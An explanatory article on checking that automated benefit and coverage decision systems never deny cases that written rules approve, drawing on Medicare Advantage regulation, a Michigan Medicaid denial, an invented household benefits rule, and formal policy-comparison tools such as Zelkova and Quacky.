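# Testing that a learned decision policy is never stricter than a written reference policy

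## Why some automated decisions may be more lenient than the rules but not stricter

Some automated decision systems must approve every case that the written rules approve, but may also approve others. This requirement usually arises where the rules entitle people to something, such as a benefit or insurance cover. Denying a case that the rules approve deprives a person of something they are legally entitled to, whereas approving an extra case costs the payer money, which the payer may have good reasons to accept.

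The *reference policy*, R, is the set of written rules that limits how strict decisions can be, expressed as a function that takes a case and returns approve or deny. M is the model that makes the decisions. The *strictness bound* requires M to approve every case that R approves, and a *violation* is a case that R approves and M denies.

### The rule in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can get it directly from the government ("traditional Medicare") or through a private insurer under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. Section 422.101 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, sets out the insurers' duties. Paragraph (a) requires them, with narrow exceptions, to cover at least all the services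 that traditional Medicare covers.

Insurers may cover more than the required minimum. They can sell supplemental benefits that Medicare lacks and waive some of Medicare's conditions. For example, traditional Medicare pays for care in a skilled nursing facility only after a qualifying hospital stay, but under paragraph (c)(2) a private insurer may cover that care without one.

Paragraph (b) lists the criteria an insurer must follow, including Medicare's national coverage determinations, the general coverage conditions in Medicare law, and the written coverage decisions of the regional contractors who handle Medicare claims. Paragraph (c) bars an insurer from denying a basic benefit based on any coverage criterion not found in (b) or (c), and requires it to consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes.

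The list has one opening, in paragraph (b)(6). Insurers may write internal coverage criteria of their own when Medicare's are "not fully established", which covers these situations:

- a general Medicare provision needs further criteria before anyone can apply it consistently
- a national or local determination explicitly allows coverage beyond the indications it lists
- Medicare has no applicable criteria at all.

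The insurer must base its internal criteria on current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature, and must publish them with the evidence and its reasoning. When the criteria supplement a general provision, the insurer must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harms, including harm from delayed care. The reference policy is therefore the text of traditional Medicare plus whatever the insurer has lawfully published to fill its gaps, so a denial based on a valid published criterion does not breach the bound.

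### Algorithms under the same rule

On 6 February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sent insurers a memo on how these paragraphs apply in practice. *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) allows insurers to use algorithms and AI to assist with coverage decisions, but they remain responsible for following every rule that governs those decisions. Insurers may deny coverage only on the permitted criteria or on another expressly permitted ground, such as an out-of-network provider or a failure to seek prior authorisation.

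In the memo's main example, a model predicts that a patient will need 16 days in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The insurer cannot use this prediction as grounds to stop paying on day 17. It must reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. The rules base coverage on the patient's current condition, whereas the prediction is an estimate drawn largely from other people's recoveries.

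CMS also wrote that published criteria are "static and unchanging", so an insurer cannot use AI to shift them over time, and that predictive tools cannot apply internal criteria unless the insurer has made them public and backed them with evidence. The law firm Reed Smith interpreted this as a response to "drift", a change in a model's behaviour as it is trained or used.

Hospitals say that insurers break these rules. In the American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on CMS Medicare Advantage, Part D Proposed Rule* (2025), one hospital described a patient who met Medicare's test for inpatient admission, which depends on whether the admitting physician expects the patient to need hospital care across two midnights. The stay did cross two midnights, but a large national insurer refused inpatient coverage because the patient did not meet the insurer's own criteria for that level of care.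 Association members also reported that insurers use AI tools to predict how long a post-acute stay will last, then end coverage at that point regardless of the patient's circumstances. Hospitals have money at stake in these disputes and the insurers are not named, so this is weak evidence of how often such denials happen. If the inpatient account is accurate, though, that denial was a violation in the sense used here.

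### Changes to the rule and its enforcement through 2026

Since the memo, CMS has changed the regulation less than it once intended. The hospital association's letter responded to a proposed rule for 2026 that would have defined internal criteria broadly, to include any third-party tool an insurer relies on to judge medical necessity unless Medicare's own documents expressly state the tool's contents. The proposal would also have barred criteria that automatically deny a basic benefit without considering the individual patient. CMS issued the final rule on 4 April 2025 but deferred the provisions on internal criteria to later rulemaking (American Hospital Association, 2025). It also decided not to finalise a separate set of proposed "guardrails" for AI (CMS, 2025).

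The rule for 2027 followed in April 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026) describes its agenda as broadly deregulatory. Its changes to consumer protection mostly concern marketing and supplemental benefits, and KFF's *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026) lists none concerning internal criteria or AI. As of 9 July 2026, section 422.101 still contained the ban on unlisted criteria, in the same words that CMS had quoted in 2024, and the test of benefits against harms, which the proposed rule for 2026 would have removed. The loss of the AI proposal therefore did not exempt algorithms from the bound, since the duty applies to a denial regardless of what produced it.

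For 2024, CMS planned audits of insurers that together serve about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, in which physicians would re-examine denied requests. Reviewing denials makes sense because every violation is a denial. Penalties range from warning letters to fines and limits on enrolment.

An insurer can publish faultless criteria and still deny people who meet them, and a review of the written criteria alone would miss this. In November 2026 UnitedHealth reported on how its insurance arm develops medical policies and found minor issues. The review did not evaluate how the insurer applies those policies, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*.

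### A wrongful denial in Michigan

*A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, from KFF Health News, describes how such a denial affected one applicant. Marie Noon has a rare inflammatory arthritis and takes eight medications a day. After losing private insurance, she applied in August 2025 for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. She qualified through Freedom to Work, a Michigan programme for disabled adults who have jobs.

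According to DB101 Michigan's *Benefits for Young People*, the written rule for that programme limits an applicant's countable income to $3,260 a month and counts only about half of earned income. A disabled worker who earns $5,000 a month and has no other income would pass, because only about $2,500 would count, but would fail if the whole $5,000 were counted.

In September the state denied Noon's application. Its notice gave incorrect income information and said she was not disabled. Her attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks that Bridges, the eligibility system that the consulting firm Deloitte runs for Michigan, did not identify Noon as disabled, even though the state already had information showing that she was. The system then used the wrong income formula. While she appealed, Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her prescriptions and saw her doctor less often. The state approved her in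 January 2026.

Kolosova gave that explanation of the cause. Michigan's health department told KFF Health News that it knew of no widespread or systemic problem with disability-based eligibility in Bridges, and Deloitte said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials of disabled people. Neither would answer detailed questions about Noon.

Bridges ran on coded rules rather than a learned model. People had specified its income formulas and the order of its checks, and when Michigan wanted a different order, it sent Deloitte a change request. One such change, in January 2025, stopped the system from placing people in a limited family-planning plan before it had evaluated every other kind of coverage. The case therefore illustrates the harm, but not a fault specific to machine learning. Coded rules also have an advantage in that an engineer can, in principle, find and correct a faulty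 step.

### The household rule

A small invented benefits rule, the *household rule*, has a similar structure and is simple enough to work through by hand. A case consists of four numbers:

- y, the household's monthly income, from 0 to 7,000 dollars
- h, the number of people in the household, from 1 to 8
- e, which is 1 if any member is elderly or disabled and 0 otherwise
- m, the household's monthly medical costs, from 0 to 2,000 dollars.

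The income limit is L(h) = 1,500 + 500(h − 1), which gives 1,500 dollars for a person living alone and 5,000 for a household of eight. R approves if y ≤ L(h). It also approves if e = 1 and y − m ≤ L(h), so a household with an elderly or disabled member may subtract its medical costs from its income. R denies all other households.

A household of three with a disabled member has an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars. Its gross income is over the limit, L(3) = 2,500, but its net income is 2,700 − 300 = 2,400, so R approves it. If M denies this household, that is a violation.

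Small changes to the case remove the problem. If the household has no elderly or disabled member, R denies it, so M may deny it too. R also denies the household if its medical costs are 150 dollars, which makes its net income 2,550 dollars. M may still approve in both cases, because the bound allows it to be more lenient than R.

### How a learned policy picks up unwritten criteria

A *learned policy* gets its behaviour from data, whereas a coded system follows conditions written by a programmer. The developers of a learned policy choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and collect past cases along with the decision made in each. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters to bring the formula's outputs closer to the recorded decisions. For a new case, the trained formula typically produces a score, and the system approves the case if the score clears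 a threshold. Large language models, which can read a case file as text, are also learned, but an agency may steer one with written instructions without training it on past decisions.

This procedure fits the formula to the record of what officials did, without checking it against the written rules. Suppose busy staff at a benefits office habitually skipped subtracting medical costs below 400 dollars. No rule permits that, and perhaps no one in the office ever stated the habit. The files would then contain many denied households with costs of 200 or 300 dollars, and a model that fits those files well would deny the household of three above. It may do so more consistently than the staff did, since an occasional careful caseworker would have subtracted the costs.

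A model can learn from a record with no mistakes and still be stricter than the rules. Suppose an office made 10,000 decisions, all correct, and in 200 of them the household qualified only because of its medical costs. A model that compares gross income with the limit and ignores medical costs agrees with the record 98% of the time. But each of its 200 errors is a violation, because it denies a household that qualifies, and all of them affect elderly and disabled people with medical bills, the group the exception was meant to help.

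The 400-dollar cut-off is the kind of unpublished criterion that CMS barred predictive tools from applying. The organisation using the model may not know that the cut-off exists, because it isn't written in a manual or a line of code. It results from the combined effect of the model's parameters, so someone has to examine the model's decisions to find it.

### Tests, counterexamples and proofs

A *test* runs M on a chosen case and compares the answer with what R requires, so a pass settles only that case. The comparison is easy for the household rule, because anyone can compute R, but harder where the written criteria are vague, as with a physician's reasonable expectation about two midnights.

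The smaller the faulty region, the more likely a batch of random tests is to pass without exposing it. If incomes and costs are whole dollars, the household rule covers 7,001 × 8 × 2 × 2,001 cases, or about 224 million. A model that ignored medical costs would violate the requirement in about 7% of them, and a hundred random cases would almost certainly expose it. Suppose instead that M goes wrong only for households of three with an elderly or disabled member, incomes from 2,651 to 2,750 dollars and medical costs from 251 to 350 dollars. R approves all 10,000 of those cases. A thousand random tests would miss all of them about 96% of the time.

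A *counterexample* is a concrete case that shows a general claim to be false. The household with h = 3, e = 1, y = 2,700 and m = 300 is a counterexample to the claim that M respects the bound, no matter how many other tests M has passed. A caseworker or a judge can confirm it by doing one subtraction and looking at M's answer, without understanding how the model works.

A *proof* establishes the claim for every case in a stated range. The crudest method is to check each case individually. At a million cases a second, a computer would check the household rule in under four minutes, and if it found no violation, the bound would hold for that model on every whole-dollar case. Real case records have far more than four entries. With just three more dollar amounts, each running from 0 to 2,000, the same check would take about 57,000 years, so a proof for a realistic model must cover whole regions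 of cases at once.

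## What "no stricter than" means exactly

The strictness bound compares R and M one case at a time. If X is the set of all possible cases, the bound is

for every x in X: if R(x) = approve, then M(x) = approve.

This restricts M only where R approves. M may approve or deny where R denies or where the written rules leave a case undetermined. Equivalently, there are no violations, meaning no x in X has R(x) = approve and M(x) = deny. Anyone who states the bound has to say which cases X includes, because a model might satisfy the household rule for every household of up to eight people and fail at nine.

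Medicaid law contains a definition of the same form. States may choose their own methods of counting an applicant's income and resources, but those methods must be "no more restrictive" than a federal or state benchmark, except in states whose requirements are stricter than those of SSI, the federal disability benefit. Under 42 CFR 435.601 (eCFR), a method is no more restrictive if it may make additional people eligible and makes nobody ineligible who would otherwise qualify. A method that excludes even one person who would otherwise qualify therefore fails, however many people it adds.

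### Equal, ordered and incomparable policies

Each policy approves a set of cases. Two policies are equal if they approve the same set. If one set lies inside the other, the policy with the smaller set is stricter and the other is more lenient. If each policy approves a case that the other denies, they are incomparable. The bound holds when R and M are equal or M is more lenient than R.

Three invented models for the household rule show the possibilities. The first uses gross income without subtracting medical costs, so it is stricter than R. The second subtracts medical costs for every household, even those without an elderly or disabled member, so it is more lenient than R. The third also subtracts medical costs for every household, but it has learned the office's practice of ignoring costs below 400 dollars. It approves a household of three with no elderly or disabled member, an income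 of 2,900 dollars and medical costs of 500 dollars, which R denies. But it denies the household of three from the earlier example, which has medical costs of 300 dollars and which R approves. This model and R are therefore incomparable, and the bound fails.

### Comparing access policies with Zelkova

Computer security has the most developed tools for this comparison. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, write access policies that specify who may read or change what. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that compares two such policies over every possible request.

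A request consists of a principal (whoever is asking), an action and a resource, along with details such as the network it comes from. AWS refuses requests by default. An allow statement in a policy grants access, and a deny statement overrides any allow. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.

In the engineers' example, a university keeps course files in a folder named cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets anybody read anything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. If p is the principal and r the file, and the action is always "read", the formulas are:

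- X: (p = students and r = exam) or (p = assistants and (r = exam or r = answers))
- Y: (r is in cs240) and not (p = students and r = answers).

Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy, X, is "less-or-equally-permissive" than another, Y. This holds when X implies Y for every request, or equivalently when no request satisfies "X and not Y". Zelkova checks this with an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints or proves that none exist. In an example from AWS, the solver takes the claim x + y > x − y and returns a counterexample such as x = 5, y = −1. If the claim also assumes that y is positive, the solver proves it.

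Y could refuse a request that X allows only if the file were outside cs240 or a student were asking for the answers. X refuses both kinds of request, so Y is no stricter than X. The reverse check fails because Y lets a student read the class roster and X does not. X is therefore strictly stricter than Y.

If X is the reference policy and Y is the policy under test, the bound holds. Y is still a bad policy, because it lets any stranger read the answers.

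Customers can also compare a policy with a *boundary policy*, which they write in the same language to mark a limit. Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own network. The boundary policy allows reads only from that network and allows every other kind of action without restriction, so a customer's policy can fail the comparison only by allowing a read from outside. The policy meets this upper limit if it implies the boundary policy.

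A lower limit reverses the implication. Backes and colleagues give the example of ensuring that a particular user can perform a specific action. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses Zelkova this way when a customer signs up, to confirm that the customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs. The strictness bound is a lower limit with R as the boundary.

Security teams more often want an upper limit on permissions. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to test each new policy against a "reference policy" that sets the maximum permissions, whereas R sets the minimum.

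Policies can also become too strict by accident. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (June 2025), which presents a similar tool for the open-source policy language Cedar, gives the example of a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view their own photos and anyone's public ones. A developer splits it into separate statements for readability, and one of them blocks all access to private photos. The tool reports the new version as less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. If R is the old policy and M is the new one, every request by an owner to view their own private photo is a violation.

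In theory, the comparison can be very slow. AWS policies may contain wildcards, such as cs240/* for everything in the folder, which make the problem PSPACE-complete. No known method solves all problems in that class quickly. In practice, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time or encounters something it cannot handle, Zelkova returns "unknown", which does not show whether the bound holds. One of the newer solvers, cvc5, now processes about a billion calls a day across Amazon's uses, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

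Zelkova can do this because both policies are text with an exact meaning. Engineers can also turn a trained network into a formula, though the formula is usually much larger.

### Counting the cases on which two policies differ

The comparison shows whether two policies differ, but not by how much. *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) presents Quacky, a tool that measures the difference by counting the requests that satisfy "P1 and not P2" and those that satisfy "P2 and not P1". It can also divide the number of requests a policy allows by the number of possible requests, which gives the chance that the policy would allow a request picked at random.

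Quacky counts the requests without listing them one by one, because listing them would take far too long. In one experiment, it counted all 130,000 or so within a second. A method that repeatedly called an ordinary solver to find another solution had counted 3,446 when it reached the 20-minute limit.

A mistake by AWS shows why the size of a difference matters. In December 2021 AWS changed a policy for its own support systems and inadvertently let them read the contents of stored files. If resource names have at most 100 characters, a simplified version of the changed policy allows 47 actions and 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ requests. Removing the file-reading action leaves 46 actions and 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ requests, about a fifth fewer. If an action that describes a job is removed instead, 46 actions also remain, but the number of requests is still 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ to three significant figures.

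The counts for the household rule can be calculated with arithmetic alone. R approves 120,092,016 of the about 224 million whole-dollar cases. The three invented models compare with R as follows.

| How M treats medical costs | Cases M approves | R approves, M denies | M approves, R denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never subtracts them | 104,084,016 | 16,008,000 | 0 |
| Subtracts them for every household | 136,100,016 | 0 | 16,008,000 |
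| Subtracts them for every household, but only if they are 400 dollars or more | 134,823,216 | 638,400 | 15,369,600 |

The bound requires the column "R approves, M denies" to be zero. The model in the last row breaks it because it denies 638,400 cases that R approves, even though it approves 14.7 million more cases than R in total and would look more lenient if only the totals were compared.

When that number is not zero, its size helps show how serious the fault is, but it is a count of possible cases, not people. A household with no income and $2,000 of medical costs counts as much in the table as a far more common one. Quacky's counts have the same weakness because they cover every possible file name, including names no real file has. A user who knows the real names can add them as a constraint.

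Incomparable policies occur in practice. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 loose descriptions of 47 access policies and asked it to write out each policy. In most cases the result was incomparable with the original. More structured descriptions worked much better. GPT-4 is an old model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

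### Four requirements that differ from the bound

Suppose an agency runs R and M on 1,000 past cases. R approves 550 and M approves 600, but M denies 40 of the 550. So M approves 510 of the cases R approves and 90 of the 450 R denies.

M wrongly denied 40 people, even though its *approval rate* makes it look more generous than R (60% versus 55%). The extra approvals went to other people. If M had approved only 40 of the 450, the two rates would be equal, but the 40 violations would remain.

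*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which M agrees with R. M agrees on 510 approvals and 360 denials, so its accuracy is 87%. A model that approves all 550 cases R approves, and also 200 of the 450 R denies, has an accuracy of only 80% but no violations among these cases. This is because accuracy gives a wrongful denial the same weight as an extra approval, while the bound does not count extra approvals.

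Measuring wrongful refusals and wrongful grants separately can reverse a conclusion. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) compares a learned access-control model with a hybrid that uses rules extracted from access logs for some requests and the model for the rest. It tests five ways of selecting the rules on one real policy. For four of them, the hybrid looked better on one kind of error and worse on the other, so a study that reported only one kind of error could have favoured either design.

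*Fairness* measures compare how M treats different groups. One common measure compares the share of each group that M approves, and another compares the share of eligible people in each group that M wrongly denies. If the 550 are 275 men and 275 women, and M denies 20 of each, the two groups have equal rates of wrongful denial, but M still commits 40 violations. A model that meets the bound wrongly denies nobody, so it automatically passes the second measure. It may still be unfair in its leniency, for instance if all its extra approvals go to men.

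The requirement closest in wording to the bound comes from research on *safe policy learning*, where a new policy must do no worse than an existing one. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, start from a fixed baseline rule. They give each policy π a value V(π), which is the expected utility of its actions and their outcomes across the whole population. A new policy is safe if

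V(π) ≥ V(baseline).

A fixed rule always takes the same action in the same kind of case, so past data cannot show what the other action would have done. The method considers every possible outcome of the untried actions that fits the data and some stated assumptions, then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. It therefore departs from the existing rule only where the change helps even then. The method was applied to a risk assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin, which recommends to judges whether to require cash bail from people awaiting trial. It kept the existing rule because the data were too noisy to justify changing the overall recommendation.

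One of their worked examples shows how a policy can be safe in this sense and still break the bound. People have two yes-or-no traits, and the baseline takes a certain action, here called approval, only for people with both. Suppose that 60% of the people it approves do well. Among those it denies, 30% of people with neither trait and 50% of people with exactly one do well. If the effects of the traits add up, 70% of people with both traits would do well without approval, so the safe policy denies all of them. The average outcome improves, but the policy now violates the bound for everyone the baseline approved.

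That trade may be reasonable if the action is a treatment that turns out to do harm, but it isn't available to an agency that owes each eligible person a benefit.

### Outcomes other than approve and deny

Most real systems have more than two outcomes, so someone has to rank them by how favourable they are to the applicant. If a ≥ b means that outcome a is at least as favourable as outcome b, the bound becomes

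for every x in X: M(x) ≥ R(x).

With only two outcomes, and approve ranked above deny, this is the same as the original bound.

The test should rank the outcome the applicant receives from the whole system, including any filters around the model. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati examined systems in which a list of hand-written deny clauses overrides a learned model. On the five public policies they studied, unchecked lists would have withheld between 16% and 78% of what the policies grant. Those denials would have happened even if the model itself was never stricter than the reference policy.

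Their access-control system has five outcomes: permit, permit with monitoring, temporary access, escalation and denial. They count monitored and temporary access as grants, and escalation as a refusal. Under this classification, replacing lasting access with an hour's access does not make the system stricter, although a nurse who loses access in the middle of a shift might consider it stricter.

**Partial awards.** If R awards 200 dollars a month and M awards 150, M commits a violation when awards are ranked by amount. An agency that reports only how many applicants received something might prefer to count any award as approval. Services are harder to rank, because ten hours of home care plus a wheelchair is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than twenty hours of home care. The test could require M to match R on every item separately, but an insurer could object that its package is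 worth more as a whole.

**Shorter approval periods.** If longer periods rank higher, approving six months where R gives twelve is a violation. This holds even if people can renew, because renewal takes effort and some eligible people will fail to complete it. A shorter award can also pay more each month. For example, 300 dollars a month for six months and 150 dollars a month for twelve both total 1,800 dollars. A ranking by total value treats these as equal, but one that compares amount and length separately makes the shorter award a violation if R gives the longer one. Similarly, in the Medicare memo's nursing-home example, an insurer that approves exactly 16 days has approved less than coverage that lasts as long as the patient meets the requirements.

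**Extra document requests.** If R requires proof of income, M can ask for it without a violation. If M asks for more proof than R does, the natural ranking puts "approve after further proof" below "approve". Agencies concerned about fraud would probably object that an applicant who sends the papers loses nothing, but some applicants do not send them. Federal Medicaid rules, in the eCFR, define a "procedural disenrollment" as a termination of eligibility, and the term usually refers to people who lose cover over paperwork rather than because they were found ineligible.

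**Delay.** An approval in March is worth less than the same approval in January, so the ranking has to account for dates. If the written rules set a deadline, a case still undecided at the deadline can count as a denial. If they don't, whoever defines the bound has to pick a deadline, and an agency with a backlog will want a late one. Someone who checked only final decisions would miss the problem in Marie Noon's case in Michigan, because the state approved her, but months late.

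**Referral to a human.** If referral ranks equal to denial, M violates the bound whenever it refers someone R approves. Developers who built referral as a safeguard may find that too harsh. Ranking referral equal to approval is worse, because a model that referred everybody would pass without deciding anything. Referral can also rank between denial and approval. The full bound would still forbid M from referring a case that R approves, but an agency could adopt a weaker bound that allows M to refer such a case and not to deny it. The agency could also treat M and the reviewer as one system and compare the final decision with R, in which case the reviewer's mistakes count too.

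**Random outputs.** A language model may approve a case file on one run and deny it on the next, so M has a probability p(x) of approving each case x. The strict version of the bound requires p(x) = 1 wherever R approves. If p(x) were 0.999 for each of 100,000 eligible applicants, M would wrongly deny about 100 of them. A vendor might still argue for a threshold such as 0.999 on the grounds that human caseworkers are inconsistent too. Repeated runs give limited reassurance, because a model that approves a case with probability 0.95 has a 36% chance of approving it twenty times in a row. If the developers remove the randomness, so that the same file always gets the same answer, the original definition applies again.

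### A limit on leniency

A model that approves everyone meets the bound, and so does Policy Y in the university example, which lets strangers read the exam answers. An agency with a budget, or with a duty to refuse some applicants, therefore usually needs a second limit.

One way to limit what M may approve is to add an upper boundary policy, U, as in Zelkova. The full requirement is then that R implies M and M implies U. For the household rule, U might subtract medical costs for every household. M would have to approve the 120,092,016 cases that R approves and deny every case that U denies, but it could approve or deny the 16,008,000 cases that R denies and U approves. If the agency made U the same as R, M would have to match R in every case.

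Another way is to cap the number or cost of extra approvals. In the sample of 1,000, M approved 90 of the 450 cases that R denied, or 20%, and an agency could set a maximum of 5%. Such a cap limits an average, so it allows some mistakes and depends on which cases people submit. That may be acceptable for extra approvals, which mainly cost money, even if the agency would never accept it for wrongful denials.

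The bound is also trivial if R approves nobody in X, since even a model that denies everyone then passes. Similarly, twelve of the deny clauses in Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's audit passed automatically because they matched no request and so could not wrongly refuse one. They added a separate check that each clause covers at least one request. A check of the strictness bound can guard against the same problem by reporting how many of the cases it covered R approves.

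## Turning a written policy into something a model can be compared with

Benefits rules and coverage criteria are written in prose, unlike AWS access policies. To compare M with them, someone must first write R as a program that takes the facts of a case and returns an answer. That person's choices determine which denials count as violations.

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, turned a law on British citizenship into a program. Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, part of the translation, about 150 rules, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The approach spread slowly. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a newer programming language for law, notes that logic programming never took hold in the large organisations that manage legal expert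 systems. Interest has since revived, and *Confidently Wrong* (2026) mentions government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany.

### Writing the rules as code

Suppose the household rule appears in an agency's manual like this: "A household's monthly income must not exceed the limit for its size. The limit is 1,500 dollars for one person, plus 500 dollars for each further person. A household with an elderly or disabled member may subtract its medical costs from its income."

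The encoder starts by listing the facts that R needs, which here are income, household size, medical costs and whether any member is elderly or disabled. Each fact needs a unit, a range and a source, such as a pay slip or a doctor's letter.

The next step is to define the policy's terms. "Must not exceed" means y ≤ L(h), so a household exactly at the limit qualifies. Other terms are defined elsewhere in the text, and a later section can change the meaning of a word that earlier rules already use. Sergot and colleagues had this problem with "parent" in the British Nationality Act. One section made a man the father of only his legitimate children, and another let children become legitimate if their parents married later. Whether somebody was a parent therefore depended on the date, so they had to modify every rule that mentioned parents.

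People can often qualify in more than one way, and each route gets its own rule. The Act had six routes to citizenship, including birth, adoption and naturalisation. The household rule has two: y ≤ L(h) and, where e = 1, y − m ≤ L(h). R approves if either holds. An encoder who misses a route makes R stricter than the text. The Act's opening section gives citizenship to a child with a qualifying parent at the time of birth, but section 48, much later, can also cover a child whose parent died before the birth. If the encoder stopped at the opening section, R would wrongly deny that child. Missing an exception that takes eligibility away makes R too lenient.

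Case files have gaps, so R also needs defaults for missing facts. The citizenship program ran in Prolog, a language that treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This works well for most exceptions, because an exception then applies only if something shows that it does. It fails for abandoned newborns, who count under the Act as children of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If both parents are unknown, a simple Prolog encoding cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it treats the contrary as shown and withholds the citizenship that the Act is meant to grant. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by letting the program treat the contrary as shown only after someone has identified both parents.

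The same question applies to medical costs in the household rule. If R treats a blank field as zero, it denies a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and 300 dollars of medical bills that nobody has entered. Whether that denial is correct depends on who has to supply the bills, which the manual above does not specify.

### Choosing cases for experts to check

A program can prove what follows from a set of rules, but not that the rules match the written policy. Sergot and colleagues compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which people also must find by trial and error. The last step is therefore to have people who know the policy decide some sample cases, and to compare their answers with R's.

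Experts have time for only a few cases, so the encoder should choose ones where mistakes are likely, such as cases on either side of a limit. For a household of three with no elderly or disabled member, R should approve an income of 2,500 dollars and deny 2,501. If a member is disabled and the income is 2,700 dollars, R should approve if medical costs are 200 dollars and deny if they are 199. Every route, exception and default needs at least one case of its own.

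A solver can find further cases if two people, or two models, encode the same text independently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tried this with nine language models and ten provisions of EU law. Each model wrote each provision as a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A language model matched conditions with the same meaning across trees, and a solver found every combination of answers for which two trees gave different results. A language model turned a selection of these combinations into short scenarios for a legal expert to judge. About half of the 304 pairs of trees that had enough in common to compare gave different results for at least one combination.

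In one scenario, a gym contract limited the gym's liability for injuries. The manager had made up the clause during the sign-up meeting, the customer could not change it, and the gym could not prove that the two had negotiated it. EU law protects consumers against some unfair terms that they did not individually negotiate. Kimi K2.5's encoding applied this protection only if the gym had drafted the term in advance and also could not prove negotiation, so the customer got no protection. Two other encodings required only one of these conditions, which Vernie and Grabmair consider the correct reading. Kimi's version would therefore be too strict as a reference policy for consumer claims.

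Comparing the encodings cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. One of the two encodings that protected the gym customer shared another error with Kimi's. Both defined a term that nobody negotiated as one drafted in advance, although the directive gives advance drafting only as one example. A lawyer who checked only the outcomes would have accepted the one that protected the customer.

Language models make it easy to produce a second encoding, but their fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked models to explain 587 AWS policies in English and then, in a fresh session, to rebuild each policy from the explanation. A solver checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests. The best model, Grok 3, succeeded for 94% of policies, and the weakest reasoning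 model for 36%, even though its explanations were consistent. Current models may do much better, as the ones tested are old. The paper also describes a dilemma that better models do not remove. Ordinary software can compile a complete, unambiguous specification without a language model, while an ambiguous one provides no correct answer to check the model's version against, so a person has to decide what the text means.

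### Checking CalFresh notices against the manual

CalFresh is California's version of SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. When a county denies or ends benefits, it must send a notice explaining why. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the explanation in a notice fits the written rules.

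They split the state's eligibility manual into provisions and had OpenAI's o1, a language model, translate each into a logical rule, using a fixed list of terms. Each rule kept a citation to its source. They then took 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and extracted the facts, the county's decision and the county's explanation from each. A solver checked whether the facts, decision and explanation in each case could all be true together with the rules.

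In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a man who lived alone because his gross income was too high. He earned 336 dollars every two weeks, so "monthly income" needed a definition. The county multiplied his earnings by 2.167 to get 728.11 dollars a month. Unemployment benefits brought the total to 2,678.41 dollars, above the limit of 2,082. The solver found this explanation consistent with the rules. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and traced it to the income provision.

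They made the same change in all 50 cases. The solver gave the expected answer every time in four of the categories and 90% of the time for student status. It was less reliable at picking out the relevant provisions, with scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

The high accuracy is weak evidence that the encoded rules are right. If a rule and an explanation both state that income over the limit means ineligibility, reversing the decision produces a contradiction whether or not the rule is complete. The system also checks only the explanation, so a contradiction shows that the county gave a bad reason, but the decision may still be correct.

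The income rule printed in the paper is incomplete. It makes an applicant ineligible whenever gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size. But the appeal decision in the paper's appendix exempts two groups from the gross-income test: households with an elderly or disabled member, and households that qualify automatically through other programmes. The San Diego man had no elderly or disabled person in his household, so the omission did not affect his case. A disabled person with the same income would be ineligible under the printed rule, even though they might qualify under the manual.

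### How the reference policy can come out too strict

An encoder can make the same mistake with the household rule by stopping at "income must not exceed the limit" and writing a policy that approves if y ≤ L(h) and denies everyone else. This policy denies 16,008,000 of the 120,092,016 whole-dollar cases that the full rule approves, or about 13%. A model that never subtracts medical costs makes the same decision as this faulty R in every case, so it passes the test with no violations even though it wrongly denies all 16,008,000 cases.

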